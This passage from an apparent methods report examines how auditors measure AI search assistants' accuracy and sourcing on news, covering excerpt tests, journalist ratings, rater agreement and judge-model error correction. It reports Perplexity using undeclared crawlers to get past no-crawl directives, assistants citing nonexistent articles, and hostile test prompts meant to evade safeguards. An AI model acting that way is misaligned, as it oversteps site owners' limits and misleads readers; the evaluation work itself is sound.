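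A cleaner test uses pages that have no copies elsewhere. For *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (2025), Cloudflare created new websites that no search engine had indexed, barred all crawlers and asked assistants about the content. An accurate, specific answer almost certainly required visiting the site. Cloudflare reported that Perplexity gave such answers, while ChatGPT's crawler read the robots.txt file and stopped. Cloudflare sells tools that block crawlers, so it has a commercial interest in the result, but an independent auditor could repeat the test cheaply.

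### Objections to the excerpt test

OpenAI said that the 2024 study "represents an atypical test of our product" and that the Tow Center had withheld its data and methodology. CJR replied that the researchers had described their methodology and observations to OpenAI but had not shared the data before publication. The article links to the data.

OpenAI was right that the task is unusual, so the 60% figure does not estimate how often assistants get ordinary news questions wrong. In 2025 CJR conceded that the test may not reflect typical use, but argued that a conventional search engine performs the task easily and that an assistant should say so when it can't find an article. This is a good defence of the test as a measure of whether assistants can find articles and whether they admit it when they can't.

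The test is a weaker basis for comparing assistants with Google. The researchers used only excerpts that Google could find, which guaranteed Google a 100% success rate and excluded any excerpt that an assistant could identify but Google could not. The filter shows that the questions had findable answers, but it doesn't measure how much better Google is.

The choice of publishers affects the totals too. Suppose an assistant identifies half the excerpts from publishers that allow its crawler and a fifth of those from publishers that block it. It will score 35% if the study has 10 publishers of each kind, but 42.5% if 15 allow the crawler and 5 block it. The researchers sought publishers with different relationships to AI companies, not a representative sample, and they warned against extrapolating to all models or news organizations.

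They also warned that rerunning the same prompts would probably produce different answers. In 2024 ChatGPT attributed a Washington Post article to The New York Times on one attempt, then identified it correctly on the next. One source of variation is whether the assistant searches the web at all. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) reports that, hours after US forces captured Venezuela's president, ChatGPT told Wired the capture had not happened. Two days later it searched the web and answered the same question correctly.

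Each excerpt was run only once, so a single answer is weak evidence, as is a score based on ten excerpts from one publisher. An average over 200 excerpts is more stable because lucky and unlucky runs partly cancel out. The percentages come without margins of error, but the gap between 37% for Perplexity and 94% for Grok 3 is far too large for chance variation between runs to explain.

### Tests of newer models

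The products behind the 2025 results have since changed, and the Tow Center does not appear to have repeated the test. CJR's list of articles by Aisvarya Chandrasekar, who co-wrote the study, shows no repeat as of 29 October 2026. The center applied a similar design to press photographs in August 2025. According to CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos*, seven chatbots correctly gave the location, date and photographer in 14 of 280 answers. GPT-5, which the researchers added when it came out, did best but succeeded just over a quarter of the time.

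The closest later test with text is the BBC test by Suzgun and colleagues, in which the chatbots scored between 69% and 96%. These scores are not comparable with the Tow Center's, because the questions asked for a fact instead of a source and offered five possible answers. Without those options, accuracy on one day's questions fell from 87% to about 70%. The prompts requested sources, but the share of answers that cited the BBC ranged from zero to 28.5%, which may partly reflect compliance with the BBC's crawler restrictions. Newer assistants can therefore find much of the day's news, but it remains unknown how often they would correctly identify the publisher of a pasted excerpt.

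## Journalists rating answers to news questions

The excerpt test works because each question has one right answer. For a question without one, such as "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", someone has to read the assistant's answer, open its sources and judge whether they support it. In two studies published in 2025, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, had journalists do this.

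### From one broadcaster to 22

For a study published in February, the BBC gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity access to its website during the test, asked them about the news and told them to use BBC articles where possible. BBC journalists with expertise in each topic then reviewed the answers (Owen, Nieman Lab, 2025). According to Advanced Television's *Study* (2025), the journalists found significant issues in 51% of all answers and factual errors in 19% of those that cited BBC content, and 13% of the quotes taken from BBC articles differed from the original or did not appear in it. Peter Archer, who directs the BBC's generative AI programme, told Borchardt (2025) that the BBC had expected some inaccuracy, but perhaps not this much.

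The BBC had rated 362 answers about its own journalism, which left open whether assistants would do better with other broadcasters and languages. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, produced jointly with the BBC and published in October 2025, tested this with 22 public broadcasters from 18 countries, working in 14 languages. The organizers took 30 core questions from the broadcasters' audiences' searches, such as "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and favoured stories that most of the broadcasters had covered.

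Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, each broadcaster put these questions to the free versions of the same four assistants, starting a new chat each time. Finland's Yle asked them in both Finnish and Swedish, so there were 23 sets of up to 120 answers. After excluding refusals, failed requests and answers that nobody was available to rate, the EBU had 2,709 answers out of a possible 2,760.

The 271 journalists rated these answers and 353 more answers to questions that some broadcasters had added about local and national news. The EBU's main percentages cover only the core questions. The journalists did not see which assistant had written an answer. They rated each answer on its accuracy, sourcing, context, separation of fact from opinion, and any opinions it added to the broadcaster's reporting. For each criterion, they could choose "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know".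 An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader.

The table shows the share of answers with significant issues, calculated from the counts in the EBU's appendix. The accuracy column excludes misquotation. Including it would raise the overall figure from 17% to 20%.

| Assistant | Answers rated | Sourcing | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 678 | 24% | 20% |
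| Copilot | 675 | 15% | 18% |
| Gemini | 675 | 72% | 14% |
| Perplexity | 681 | 15% | 16% |
| All four | 2,709 | 31% | 17% |

Gemini had by far the most sourcing problems but the fewest problems with factual accuracy, which is possible because an answer can be true even if its reader can't check it. Gemini gave 483 of the 848 answers with significant sourcing issues, and without it the overall rate of such issues would be 18%.

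The products have changed since these figures were collected. ChatGPT, for example, was then running GPT-4o. In the BBC's data, the share of answers with significant issues of any kind had already fallen from 51% to 37% between the two studies. EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but it does not appear to have published another international round. Advanced Television still cited the October 2025 results in July 2026, when the EBU called for enforceable accountability from AI companies.

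### What the 31% contains

The journalists answered the question "Are the claims in the response supported by the sources the assistant provides?" The EBU's sourcing category also includes every answer that doesn't link to a specific page. A correct answer with no links therefore counts the same as an answer that cites a page contradicting it.

This matters most for Gemini, which gave no direct source in 42% of its answers. In 54%, it made a wrong or unverifiable sourcing claim, such as "according to RTVE and other sources", with no link or a link to a different organization. No other assistant did this in more than 4% of answers. Missing links are only part of Gemini's problem. Only one of the 237 answers that the BBC rated in this study lacked a direct source, but 47% of Gemini's answers to the BBC had significant sourcing issues.

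The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), which accompanied the study, divides sourcing problems into 14 faults in five groups.

| Group | Faults | Example from the study | What a rater has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing sources | 2 | Copilot gives no links in an answer about Orbán | Decide which claims need a source |
| Irrelevant or unsuitable sources | 6 | Copilot cites a 2006 article for a vaccine trial it describes as under way | Judge relevance, age and reliability |
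| Source doesn't support the claim | 1 | ChatGPT gives export figures that neither cited page contains | Read the page |
| Sources that are hard to open or check | 2 | Gemini links to articles by Norway's NRK that never existed | Open the link and ask the publisher if it fails |
| Misleading attribution | 3 | Gemini credits CBC News but gives five links to other sites | Compare the wording with the links |

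The EBU gives frequencies for only a few of these faults. Recording each fault separately preserves detail that can't be recovered from a single overall rating, and an auditor can still add the faults up later.

### The instruction and the lifted blocks

The study was realistic in some ways, since it used free products, default settings and the kinds of questions people ask. But the recommended wording began each question with an instruction such as "Use NPR sources where possible." The broadcasters wanted to see how assistants handled their journalism. They did not penalize answers for using other sources.

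The instruction probably strongly affected which sources the assistants chose. In 82% of the answers, the assistant used or referred to the broadcaster's content. In Suzgun and colleagues' test, which didn't ask for BBC articles, the BBC's highest share was 28.5%, though crawler restrictions may partly explain the lower figure. The EBU study therefore can't show how often assistants choose public broadcasters in ordinary use.

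The instruction may also have caused some of the faults. The EBU suspects that, because the prompt asked for certain broadcasters, Gemini credited them even when it had not linked to them. Perplexity said that RTP, Portugal's public broadcaster, had no information on why people hate Tesla, although RTP had published articles about it. A user who had not asked for RTP's coverage would probably not have received that false statement. An auditor could measure the effect by asking every question with and without the instruction.

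Many of the broadcasters normally block AI crawlers. They lifted their blocks for the test to see how assistants use articles they can access, then restored them. Ordinary users at other times would have had assistants with less access. With the blocks in place, the 31% could have been higher or lower, because an assistant that can't reach a broadcaster's articles may find worse sources but also has fewer chances to misrepresent that broadcaster.

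Lifting a block doesn't guarantee access either. The crawler has to return, and the pages have to enter the search index. Broadcasters have an advantage over other auditors because they can check their own server logs to see whether the crawler came back before the test began.

### Raters with an interest in the result

The broadcasters had reasons to want a critical result. Press Gazette reported that after the BBC's study, the broadcaster's head of news, Deborah Turness, said AI companies were "playing with fire". When the EBU announced its results, it also called on regulators to enforce existing laws on information integrity, digital services and media pluralism. CBC and Radio-Canada, which both took part, are among several Canadian media organizations suing OpenAI.

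This is a reason to check how strict the journalists were, though it doesn't make their ratings wrong. They were well placed to do the work because they knew the stories and the languages and could ask colleagues whether a cited article had ever existed.

Hiding the assistants' names keeps a rater's dislike of Google from affecting Google's results, but a rater who dislikes chatbots could still be unfair to all four companies. An auditor could test for this by mixing in answers written by journalists, in the same format, and seeing how many of them the raters flag. The EBU study had no such comparison, so a reader can't tell how often a careful person's answers would have failed. The EBU's report also contains no replies from the companies. Sending them the flagged answers before publication would give them a chance to identify mistakes in the ratings.

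Some of the standards are also specific to journalism. Several broadcasters objected to answers that relied on Wikipedia, which made up 58% of the 108 sources in ChatGPT's answers to Radio-Canada. Many readers would accept Wikipedia as a source for an astronaut's return date, so an auditor should distinguish pages that don't support the claim from pages that a journalist would have replaced with a better source.

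### Would another journalist have agreed?

To help make the ratings consistent, the EBU gave the journalists written and video briefings, definitions, and examples of the difference between "some" and "significant" issues. Each broadcaster's project team then checked that every significant issue was clearly evidenced and correctly classified, and a central team checked again. These checks are good at removing false alarms but less likely to find problems in answers that the journalist had passed, so if anything, they probably lowered the percentages.

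The EBU does not report having two journalists rate the same answers independently, and it gives no measure of agreement. This is a serious gap because the share of answers with significant sourcing issues ranged from 14% to 51% across broadcasters, although the core questions were the same. With about 120 answers per broadcaster, chance would usually move a rate of 31% by no more than about 8 percentage points.

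Part of the variation probably reflects real differences between languages, since assistants were more likely to include links when they answered in English, for example. The EBU acknowledges that differences in how journalists applied the scale probably contributed too. The published results can't separate these explanations, because each broadcaster rated only the answers to its own prompts. Germany's ARD and ZDF and Switzerland's SRF all worked in German, so they could have rated some of each other's answers. If ARD's journalists flagged twice as many of these shared answers as SRF's did, the difference would have to come from the raters.

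Cohen's kappa is a common measure of how much two raters agree when they judge the same answers. It corrects for agreement that happens by luck.

| | B flags the answer | B does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags the answer | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| A does not | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 80 answers, so the observed agreement $p_o$ is 0.80. Each rater flags 30% of the answers. If they did so at random, both would flag an answer 9% of the time (0.30 × 0.30) and both would pass it 49% of the time (0.70 × 0.70). The agreement expected by chance, $p_e$, is therefore 0.58, and kappa is

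$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.80 - 0.58}{1 - 0.58} \approx 0.52$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. These raters achieved about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. Each rater flagged a problem in 30% of answers. Both flagged the same 20%, and at least one flagged 40%, so the rule for settling disagreements could double the reported rate.

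Kappa can hide a difference in strictness between raters. Suppose A flags all 20 disputed answers and B flags none of them. A now flags 40% of all answers and B flags 20%, but kappa rises slightly, to 0.55. Kappa also drops when problems are rare. If both raters flag 2 answers, both pass 78 and they split the other 20 evenly, they still agree on 80%, but kappa is only 0.05. Auditors should therefore publish the full table along with kappa.

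On a scale like the EBU's, weighted kappa gives more weight to a disagreement between "no issues" and "significant issues" than to one between neighbouring ratings. Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure, can be used when many raters each see only some of the answers. No measure of agreement can detect a bias that all the raters share, so some raters should come from outside the organization running the audit.

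### Writing the guide and settling disputes

The EBU's toolkit is a good basis for a rating guide because it defines each fault and gives examples. However, the faults it defines overlap, and some of the definitions leave much to the rater's judgment. For example, the ferry answer gave "within three weeks" where the operator's notice read "at least three weeks". One rater might call this a slip in wording, while another might call it a significant issue because a reader could book a crossing that doesn't exist. The guide could settle such cases with a rule that a page fails to support a claim if it gives a different limit, date or amount.

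The guide should also tell raters to judge each claim against its own source and to copy the passage that decided their rating, so that someone else can check it. It needs a rule for paywalled pages, which the toolkit treats as a fault because readers can't easily verify them. It also needs a rule for when to choose "don't know", as the EBU's journalists did when rating the sourcing of 44 answers.

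The EBU found that a journalist could need several hours to check a single answer, so rating everything twice is rarely affordable. At two hours each, a second rating of 200 answers would take 400 hours. A workable procedure is:

1. Have two people rate about 30 practice answers, discuss their disagreements and revise the guide. Leave these answers out of the results.
2. Remove the assistants' names, give all the answers the same layout and shuffle them. Keep screenshots for a separate rating of how each product displays its links.
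3. Ask raters to guess which assistant wrote each answer. Copilot's short answers or Perplexity's long lists of links may give them away. With four assistants in equal numbers, a success rate well above 25% means that the blinding partly failed.
4. Draw a random subset from all the answers, including those that the first rater passed, and give it to a second rater who can't see the first ratings.
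5. Calculate agreement from these original ratings, before any discussion or quality check. Two raters who talk can reach complete agreement even when the guide is unclear.
6. Give each disputed answer to a third rater who doesn't know how the others voted, and publish the results before and after this step.

A larger subset gives the auditor a more precise estimate of agreement. With 100 answers, the 95% confidence interval for a kappa of 0.52 runs from roughly 0.34 to 0.71, and 400 answers would make it about half as wide. The subset can also help correct the main result. If the first raters flagged 30% of the subset but only 25% remained flagged after disputes were settled, the auditor has reason to think the rate for the other answers is also too high.

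## Automated checks of whether a source supports a claim

The EBU's method takes several hours per answer, which is too slow for an audit of thousands of answers. Larger audits use a judge model, a language model that scores an assistant's answers. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used one to compare statements with sources about 80,000 times, which would have cost too much to do by hand. Judge models make mistakes, but an auditor can measure how often and correct the results for them.

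### From an answer to a verdict

A typical check has five steps:

1. Split the answer into claims that make sense on their own. "It stopped on 3 March after inspectors found cracks" becomes one claim about the date of the Ellery ferry's last crossing and another about the reason.
2. Link each claim to its citations.
3. Save the text of the cited pages as soon as the answer arrives.
4. Give the judge model each claim with the text of its pages, and ask whether they support it and which passage shows this.
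5. Have people judge a random sample of the claims without seeing the model's verdicts, and count the model's misses and false alarms.

The first step, splitting an answer into claims, can miss some of them. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) used a model to split AI Overviews into claims and checked its output for 100 Overviews. Only 24 of the 1,379 claims it produced were faulty, but it left out 273 facts, about one in six, so the judge never assessed them.

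In the second step, the auditor must choose whether to compare a claim only with the pages attached to it or with every page the answer cites. Suppose an answer attaches the operator's notice to the claim about the cracks, but only the national news site, which it cites elsewhere, mentions them. The claim passes only if the auditor checks every cited page. Checking only the attached pages suits an audit of whether readers will find the evidence when they click the citation.

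### Citation recall and precision

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined two measures that auditors still use:

$$\text{citation recall} = \frac{\text{statements that their citations fully support}}{\text{all statements that need support}}$$

$$\text{citation precision} = \frac{\text{citations that support their statement}}{\text{all citations}}$$

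They treated every sentence as a statement except those that make no claim about the outside world, such as remarks about the assistant itself. A citation that supports part of a sentence counts towards precision only if the sentence's citations together support all of it and none does so alone.

Here is a new version of the ferry answer:

| Sentence | What its citations contain | Fully supported? | Citations that count |
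|---|---|---|---|
| The ferry stopped on 3 March after inspectors found cracks | Operator's notice: the date. National site: the cracks | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| It will be back within three weeks | Operator's notice: "at least three weeks" | No | 0 of 1 |
| A replacement boat runs twice a day | No citation | No | None |
| The search found no report of who will pay | No citation | Excluded | None |

Recall is 1/3 and precision is 2/3. If the national site also gave the date, it would support the first sentence by itself. The operator's notice would then stop counting and precision would fall to 1/3, even though the reader would have better evidence.

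In early 2023, Liu and colleagues put 1,450 questions to each of four products and had 34 crowd workers score the answers. Average recall was 51.5% and average precision was 74.5%. Bing Chat had the highest precision, 89.5%, and copied most closely from its sources. An answer that copies its source can easily score well on support without answering the question, so auditors should score relevance separately.

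### Correcting for the judge's errors

Suppose a judge model flags 15% of an assistant's claims as unsupported. Its sensitivity is the share of unsupported claims that it flags, and its specificity is the share of supported claims that it passes. The flagged claims are a mixture of correct flags and false alarms:

$$\text{observed rate} = \text{true rate} \times \text{sensitivity} + (1 - \text{true rate}) \times (1 - \text{specificity})$$

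Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

With a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.92, the estimated share of unsupported claims is 0.07/0.77, or 9%. In a sample of 1,000 claims, about 91 would be unsupported. The judge would flag 77 of these, but it would also wrongly flag 73 of the 909 supported claims. Nearly half of its flags would therefore be false alarms, even though it would classify more than 90% of all claims correctly.

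The two error rates are themselves estimates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a variance that includes this uncertainty. If *p* is the observed rate, π the corrected rate, *Se* the sensitivity and *Sp* the specificity, it is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\pi) \approx \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\pi)^2\,\dfrac{Sp(1-Sp)}{m_0} + \pi^2\,\dfrac{Se(1-Se)}{m_1}}{(Se+Sp-1)^2}$$

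where *n* is the number of claims that the model judged, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of supported and unsupported claims that people labelled.

With 1,000 judged claims and 100 hand-labelled claims of each kind, the 95% interval around 9% runs from about 2% to 16%. An auditor who treated the error rates as exact would report 6% to 12%. Most of the extra width comes from uncertainty about the specificity, because most claims are supported, so a small change in the false-alarm rate affects many of them. Labelling 400 supported claims instead of 100 would narrow the interval to about 5% to 13%.

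The formula treats claims as independent, but claims from the same answer often share a source or a mistake. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) dealt with a similar problem when correcting a judge's comparisons of reviews of scientific papers. It repeatedly resampled whole papers and recalculated the result. An auditor of assistants could do the same with whole answers.

The corrected estimate becomes unstable when the judge's sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, because the correction then divides by a number close to zero (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). If the judge flags nothing, its verdicts can't set a limit on the true rate without independent human labels (*Catching One in Five*, 2026). The judge's error rates must also refer to the same unit as the observed rate, so an auditor can't use a sensitivity measured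 on whole answers to correct a rate for single claims.

The judge's error rate can differ between assistants. Suppose 9% of each of two assistants' claims are unsupported, but one assistant writes long, heavily qualified sentences on which the judge's specificity is only 0.85. The judge would flag 21% of that assistant's claims and 15% of the other's. To avoid reporting a difference that doesn't exist, the auditor should hand-label claims from each assistant.

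### Three estimates for AI Overviews

Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026, which produced 7,583 AI Overviews. They used a Grok model to compare 98,020 claims with the text of every page cited in the same overview, except social media pages. The model classified 11.0% of the claims as unsupported. No cited page mentioned 7.0% of the claims, a cited page contradicted 2.7%, and the cited pages disagreed about 1.4%. Every claim had support in 42% of the overviews the researchers could check.

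Two people then checked 100 verdicts, 20 from each of the judge's five categories. They confirmed all 60 verdicts that a claim was unsupported, but found that the judge had been too generous in two of the other 40. Because the sample was drawn by verdict, it shows how often each verdict is right, not the judge's sensitivity or specificity. If both of those claims were really unsupported, about 5% of the claims that the judge passed were too, and the true rate of unsupported claims would be about 15%. This estimate is uncertain because it extrapolates from 40 verdicts to 87,000 passed claims. Missing social media pages could instead lower the rate, to about 5.3% if those pages supported every flagged claim that they might have.

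Results were much worse for health questions. In September 2026, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (*Does the Citation Matter?*, 2026) sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations. They compared each statement in the answers with the pages attached to it using HallOumi, a publicly available claim-checking model, which classified 47.1% of 12,175 statements as supported.

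They then hand-labelled 100 statements. HallOumi had accepted 51 of the 67 that people judged supported and rejected 30 of the other 33. The correction applies equally well to a rate of supported statements, where sensitivity is the share of supported statements that the judge accepts. It raised the estimate to 56.7%, with an interval from 45.3% to 68.6%. Another 4,996 factual statements had no citation. Counting them as unsupported, as citation recall does, would lower the corrected estimate to about 40%.

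Oumi, the company behind HallOumi, did its own study for The New York Times. *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) reports that 67% of 4,876 claims had support. Oumi used a newer version of its model and checked the model's results by hand on a sample of 25 overviews. The company sells tools for building such models, so it has an interest in showing that they find problems.

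| Study | Questions | Text given to the judge | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches | All cited pages except social media | 89.0% |
| Webb | Difficult factual questions | Only the passages that the links point to | 67% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Health conversations | Pages attached to the statement | 47.1%, or 56.7% corrected |

The studies differ in their questions, linking rules and judges, so the table can't show how much each difference matters. They also count different things. The health study counts a whole paragraph or bullet point as one statement, which passes if at least half of its factual sentences pass. Running two judges and both linking rules on one set of overviews would separate some of these effects.

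Webb also compared 158 questions that Oumi had asked under both Gemini 2 and Gemini 3. The share of all answers that were correct rose from 89% to 94%, but the share that were correct and contained an unsupported claim rose from 37% to 56%. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* wrongly gives the last two figures as shares of correct answers. Google replied that the study had "serious holes", partly because the questions don't represent real searches. That objection is a good reason not to apply the 67% to ordinary use.

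### When the judge and the assistant share a model

*DeepTRACE* tested nine products or modes with 303 questions in August 2025. Several were "deep research" modes, which search repeatedly and write long reports. The researchers recorded which sources each statement cited and had GPT-5 decide which sources supported it. The table shows the share of relevant statements that no listed source supported and the share of citations whose page supported the statement (citation accuracy).

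| Product | Unsupported statements | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, deep research | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| GPT-5, web search | 58.9% | 31.4% |
| YouChat, deep research | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Perplexity, deep research | 97.5% | 58.0% |
| Copilot, Think Deeper | 90.2% | 62.1% |
| Gemini, deep research | 53.6% | 50.3% |

GPT-5 was therefore judging products built on GPT-5, and one of them came first. A judge might be more likely to accept claims that resemble its own writing, or might make the same factual errors as the assistant. But GPT-5's web search had the lowest citation accuracy in the table, which doesn't fit simple favouritism well. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues compared the judge with human labels on 100 tasks and found a correlation of 0.62. One overall correlation doesn't show whether the judge was more lenient towards its own company's products, and it doesn't provide either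 of the error rates needed to correct the judge's results. An auditor could add a second judge from a company with no product in the test and hand-label the claims on which the two judges disagree.

Perplexity's figures are hard to reconcile. Its average report had about six citations, and at 58% accuracy, three or four of them would be accurate. But only about seven of its 30 statements were labelled relevant to the question, and if 97.5% of those lacked support, most reports had no supported relevant statement. Nearly all the accurate citations would then have to belong to statements labelled irrelevant. That is possible, but the judge may also have mislabelled relevance. The paper also gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3% in its text. The ranking is therefore weak evidence of how these products compared, even in August 2025.

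### Sources written by AI

A page can support a claim and still be a poor source, for example if a language model wrote it and nobody checked the facts. Allaham and Diakopoulos put 712 real queries about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, flagged about 16% of the 19,154 cited pages whose text they retrieved. The rate was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

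They tested Pangram first. It flagged none of 200 human-written texts from before 2022 as AI-generated, but missed 31.4% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written text. They therefore describe the 16% as a lower bound.

This holds only if false alarms are rare. Finding none in 200 texts is compatible with a rate of nearly 2%, and the rate could be higher on pages that assistants cite. The test used research abstracts, Wikipedia pages, Reddit posts and news articles, while a cited page might be formulaic health advice or human writing polished with AI. The table shows the correction using Pangram's measured miss rate and several possible false-alarm rates.

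| False-alarm rate | ChatGPT (7.3% flagged) | All sources (16% flagged) | Copilot (27.8% flagged) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.6% | 23.3% | 40.5% |
| 2% | 8.0% | 21.0% | 38.7% |
| 5% | 3.6% | 17.3% | 35.8% |
| 10% | 0% | 10.2% | 30.4% |

Low estimates are the most sensitive to false alarms. ChatGPT's 7.3% stops being a lower bound once the false alarm rate exceeds about 2.5%, while the overall figure remains one up to about 6%. In the last row, the formula gives a negative number for ChatGPT, which auditors usually report as zero. The miss rate is also uncertain, because nobody confirmed that AI wrote all 105 articles. A better test would use recent pages of the kinds that assistants cite, from publishers willing to document how they wrote them.

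### Missing and changed pages

Every study failed to retrieve some pages. In *DeepTRACE*, the program that collected pages failed on about 15% of addresses because of paywalls, dead links and similar problems. Agnoli and colleagues tried up to six methods for each page, ending with the Internet Archive's saved copies, and still could not read 11.7% of the pages that the overviews cited. They set aside 2,618 statements because a missing page might have supported them. If all had support, the uncorrected support rate would rise from 47.1% to 56.5%, and if none did, it would fall to 38.8%. Reporting both limits is safer than assuming that missing pages resemble the rest.

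A dead link counts as a failure if the audit measures what readers can verify, but as missing data if it measures whether the assistant represents its sources faithfully. A paywalled page is harder to classify because only subscribers can check it. Xu and colleagues kept whatever text was visible, so their judge may have flagged claims as unsupported when the evidence was behind the paywall.

Pages can also change between the answer and the check. In the same study, only 48% of claims in the climate category had support, mostly because people were searching for the weather. The researchers sometimes saved the forecast pages hours or days after Google had written the overview, when the temperatures had changed. An archived copy can instead be too old if it predates the answer. Auditors should record when they saved each page and analyse fast-changing topics separately.

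### Support, truth and origin

A page that supports a claim can be wrong. Agnoli and colleagues also scored the overviews against lists of points that physicians had written for each question, using GPT-4.1 as the judge. The overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. These scores had almost no correlation with the share of statements that the citations supported, and overviews without citations scored about as well as the others. Checking support therefore can't replace checking accuracy, at least for questions like these.

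The model may have written much of each answer from its training and attached citations afterwards. It may also have used the pages, but the pages lacked the advice that physicians wanted. The study can't show which explanation is right. Oumi had the same difficulty, since it could not know what text Google had given Gemini and had to assume that the text included the cited passages.

For the same reason, a page that supports an answer may not be the page the answer came from. A judge model would correctly pass a claim that cites the national site's rewrite, even if the assistant took the claim from the Ellery Courier. To test where an answer came from, an auditor could adapt Cloudflare's method and put a harmless invented detail, such as the name of a fictional boat, on a new page. An answer without the detail would prove little, because the assistant may have read the page and left the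 detail out.

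## How the choice of questions shapes the result

Using hand-labelled claims to correct for a judge model's mistakes doesn't fix a question set that misrepresents what people ask. Two 2025 studies of the same Russian websites reached very different results, largely because they used different questions.

In March 2025, NewsGuard, a US company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported that ten chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network in a third of their answers (*A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools*). The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin accounts, and it published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024. In October 2025, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues reported a rate of 5% in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. They had collected the chatbots'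 answers on 22 April, less than seven weeks after NewsGuard's report, so product updates probably explain little of the difference.

### Two tests of one network

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 (ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Grok) |
| Questions | 15 false claims, each in three wordings | 13 false claims, each in one wording |
| Wording | Neutral, leading and hostile | Neutral |
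| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Repeated the false claim | 33.6% | 5.0% |
| Linked to a Pravda site | 12.4% | 8.2% |

The studies' results agree much more closely on links than on repeated claims, and the wording of the prompts is one likely reason. NewsGuard used neutral prompts that asked whether a claim was true, leading prompts that assumed it was, and hostile prompts designed to make the chatbot produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for evading safeguards. A third of the 450 answers came from the hostile prompts.

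NewsGuard left the results for each wording out of its report but gave a figure to the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle. Walter and Muros (2025) write in the broadcaster's article *How do I spot errors in AI chatbots?* that neutral and leading prompts drew a wrong answer in around 16% of all cases. If that means 16% of the 300 answers to such prompts, hostile prompts must have drawn wrong answers in 103 of 150 cases, or 69%. If it means 16% of all 450 answers, the rates are 24% for neutral and leading prompts and 53% for hostile ones. Either way, the hostile prompts raised the overall rate considerably.

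Leading prompts probably also raised the rate at which chatbots repeated false claims in NewsGuard's audit. NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", although Ukraine's president had never banned Donald Trump's social network, and six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim as fact. Alyukov and colleagues asked "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", and none of the 32 answers linked to a Pravda site. An assistant can answer the second question correctly with a simple no, but it has to reject the premise of the first. The two studies also used different sets of chatbots on different dates, so an auditor who wanted to isolate the effect of wording would put both versions to the same assistants on the same day.

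The scoring also differed. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a caveat urging caution, whereas Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. In their data, 20 answers that linked to Pravda sites described the claim as unverified or said that reports conflicted. Counting all 20 as repetitions would raise their rate from 5% to 10%. Cautious answers without Pravda links could raise it further, but the difference in scoring is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

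### Topics with little reliable coverage

Alyukov and colleagues took five prompts from NewsGuard's report. Three others concerned broad claims that major media had debunked, such as NATO forces fighting in Ukraine, and five closely matched details in Pravda stories. The study's appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*, gives the number of links for each prompt.

| Kind of claim | Prompts | Answers linking to a Pravda site | Copilot answers doing so |
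|---|---|---|---|
| Broad and widely debunked | 3 | 0 of 96 | 0 of 24 |
| From NewsGuard's report | 5 | 14 of 160 (9%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| Details from Pravda stories | 5 | 20 of 160 (13%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |

All 34 answers that linked to a Pravda site came from five of the 13 prompts. The overall rate was 8%, but it would have been 11% without the three broad claims and zero with only those claims. Copilot's rate varies even more, from zero to 50%, depending on the prompts.

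The researchers attribute this pattern to data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little. When an assistant searches for a supposed weapons laboratory in Armenia, the Pravda network may have published most of what it finds. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes similar evidence from Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and other researchers. Models rejected false narratives 93% of the time when at least one certified fact-checker had addressed them, and 76% of the time when none had.

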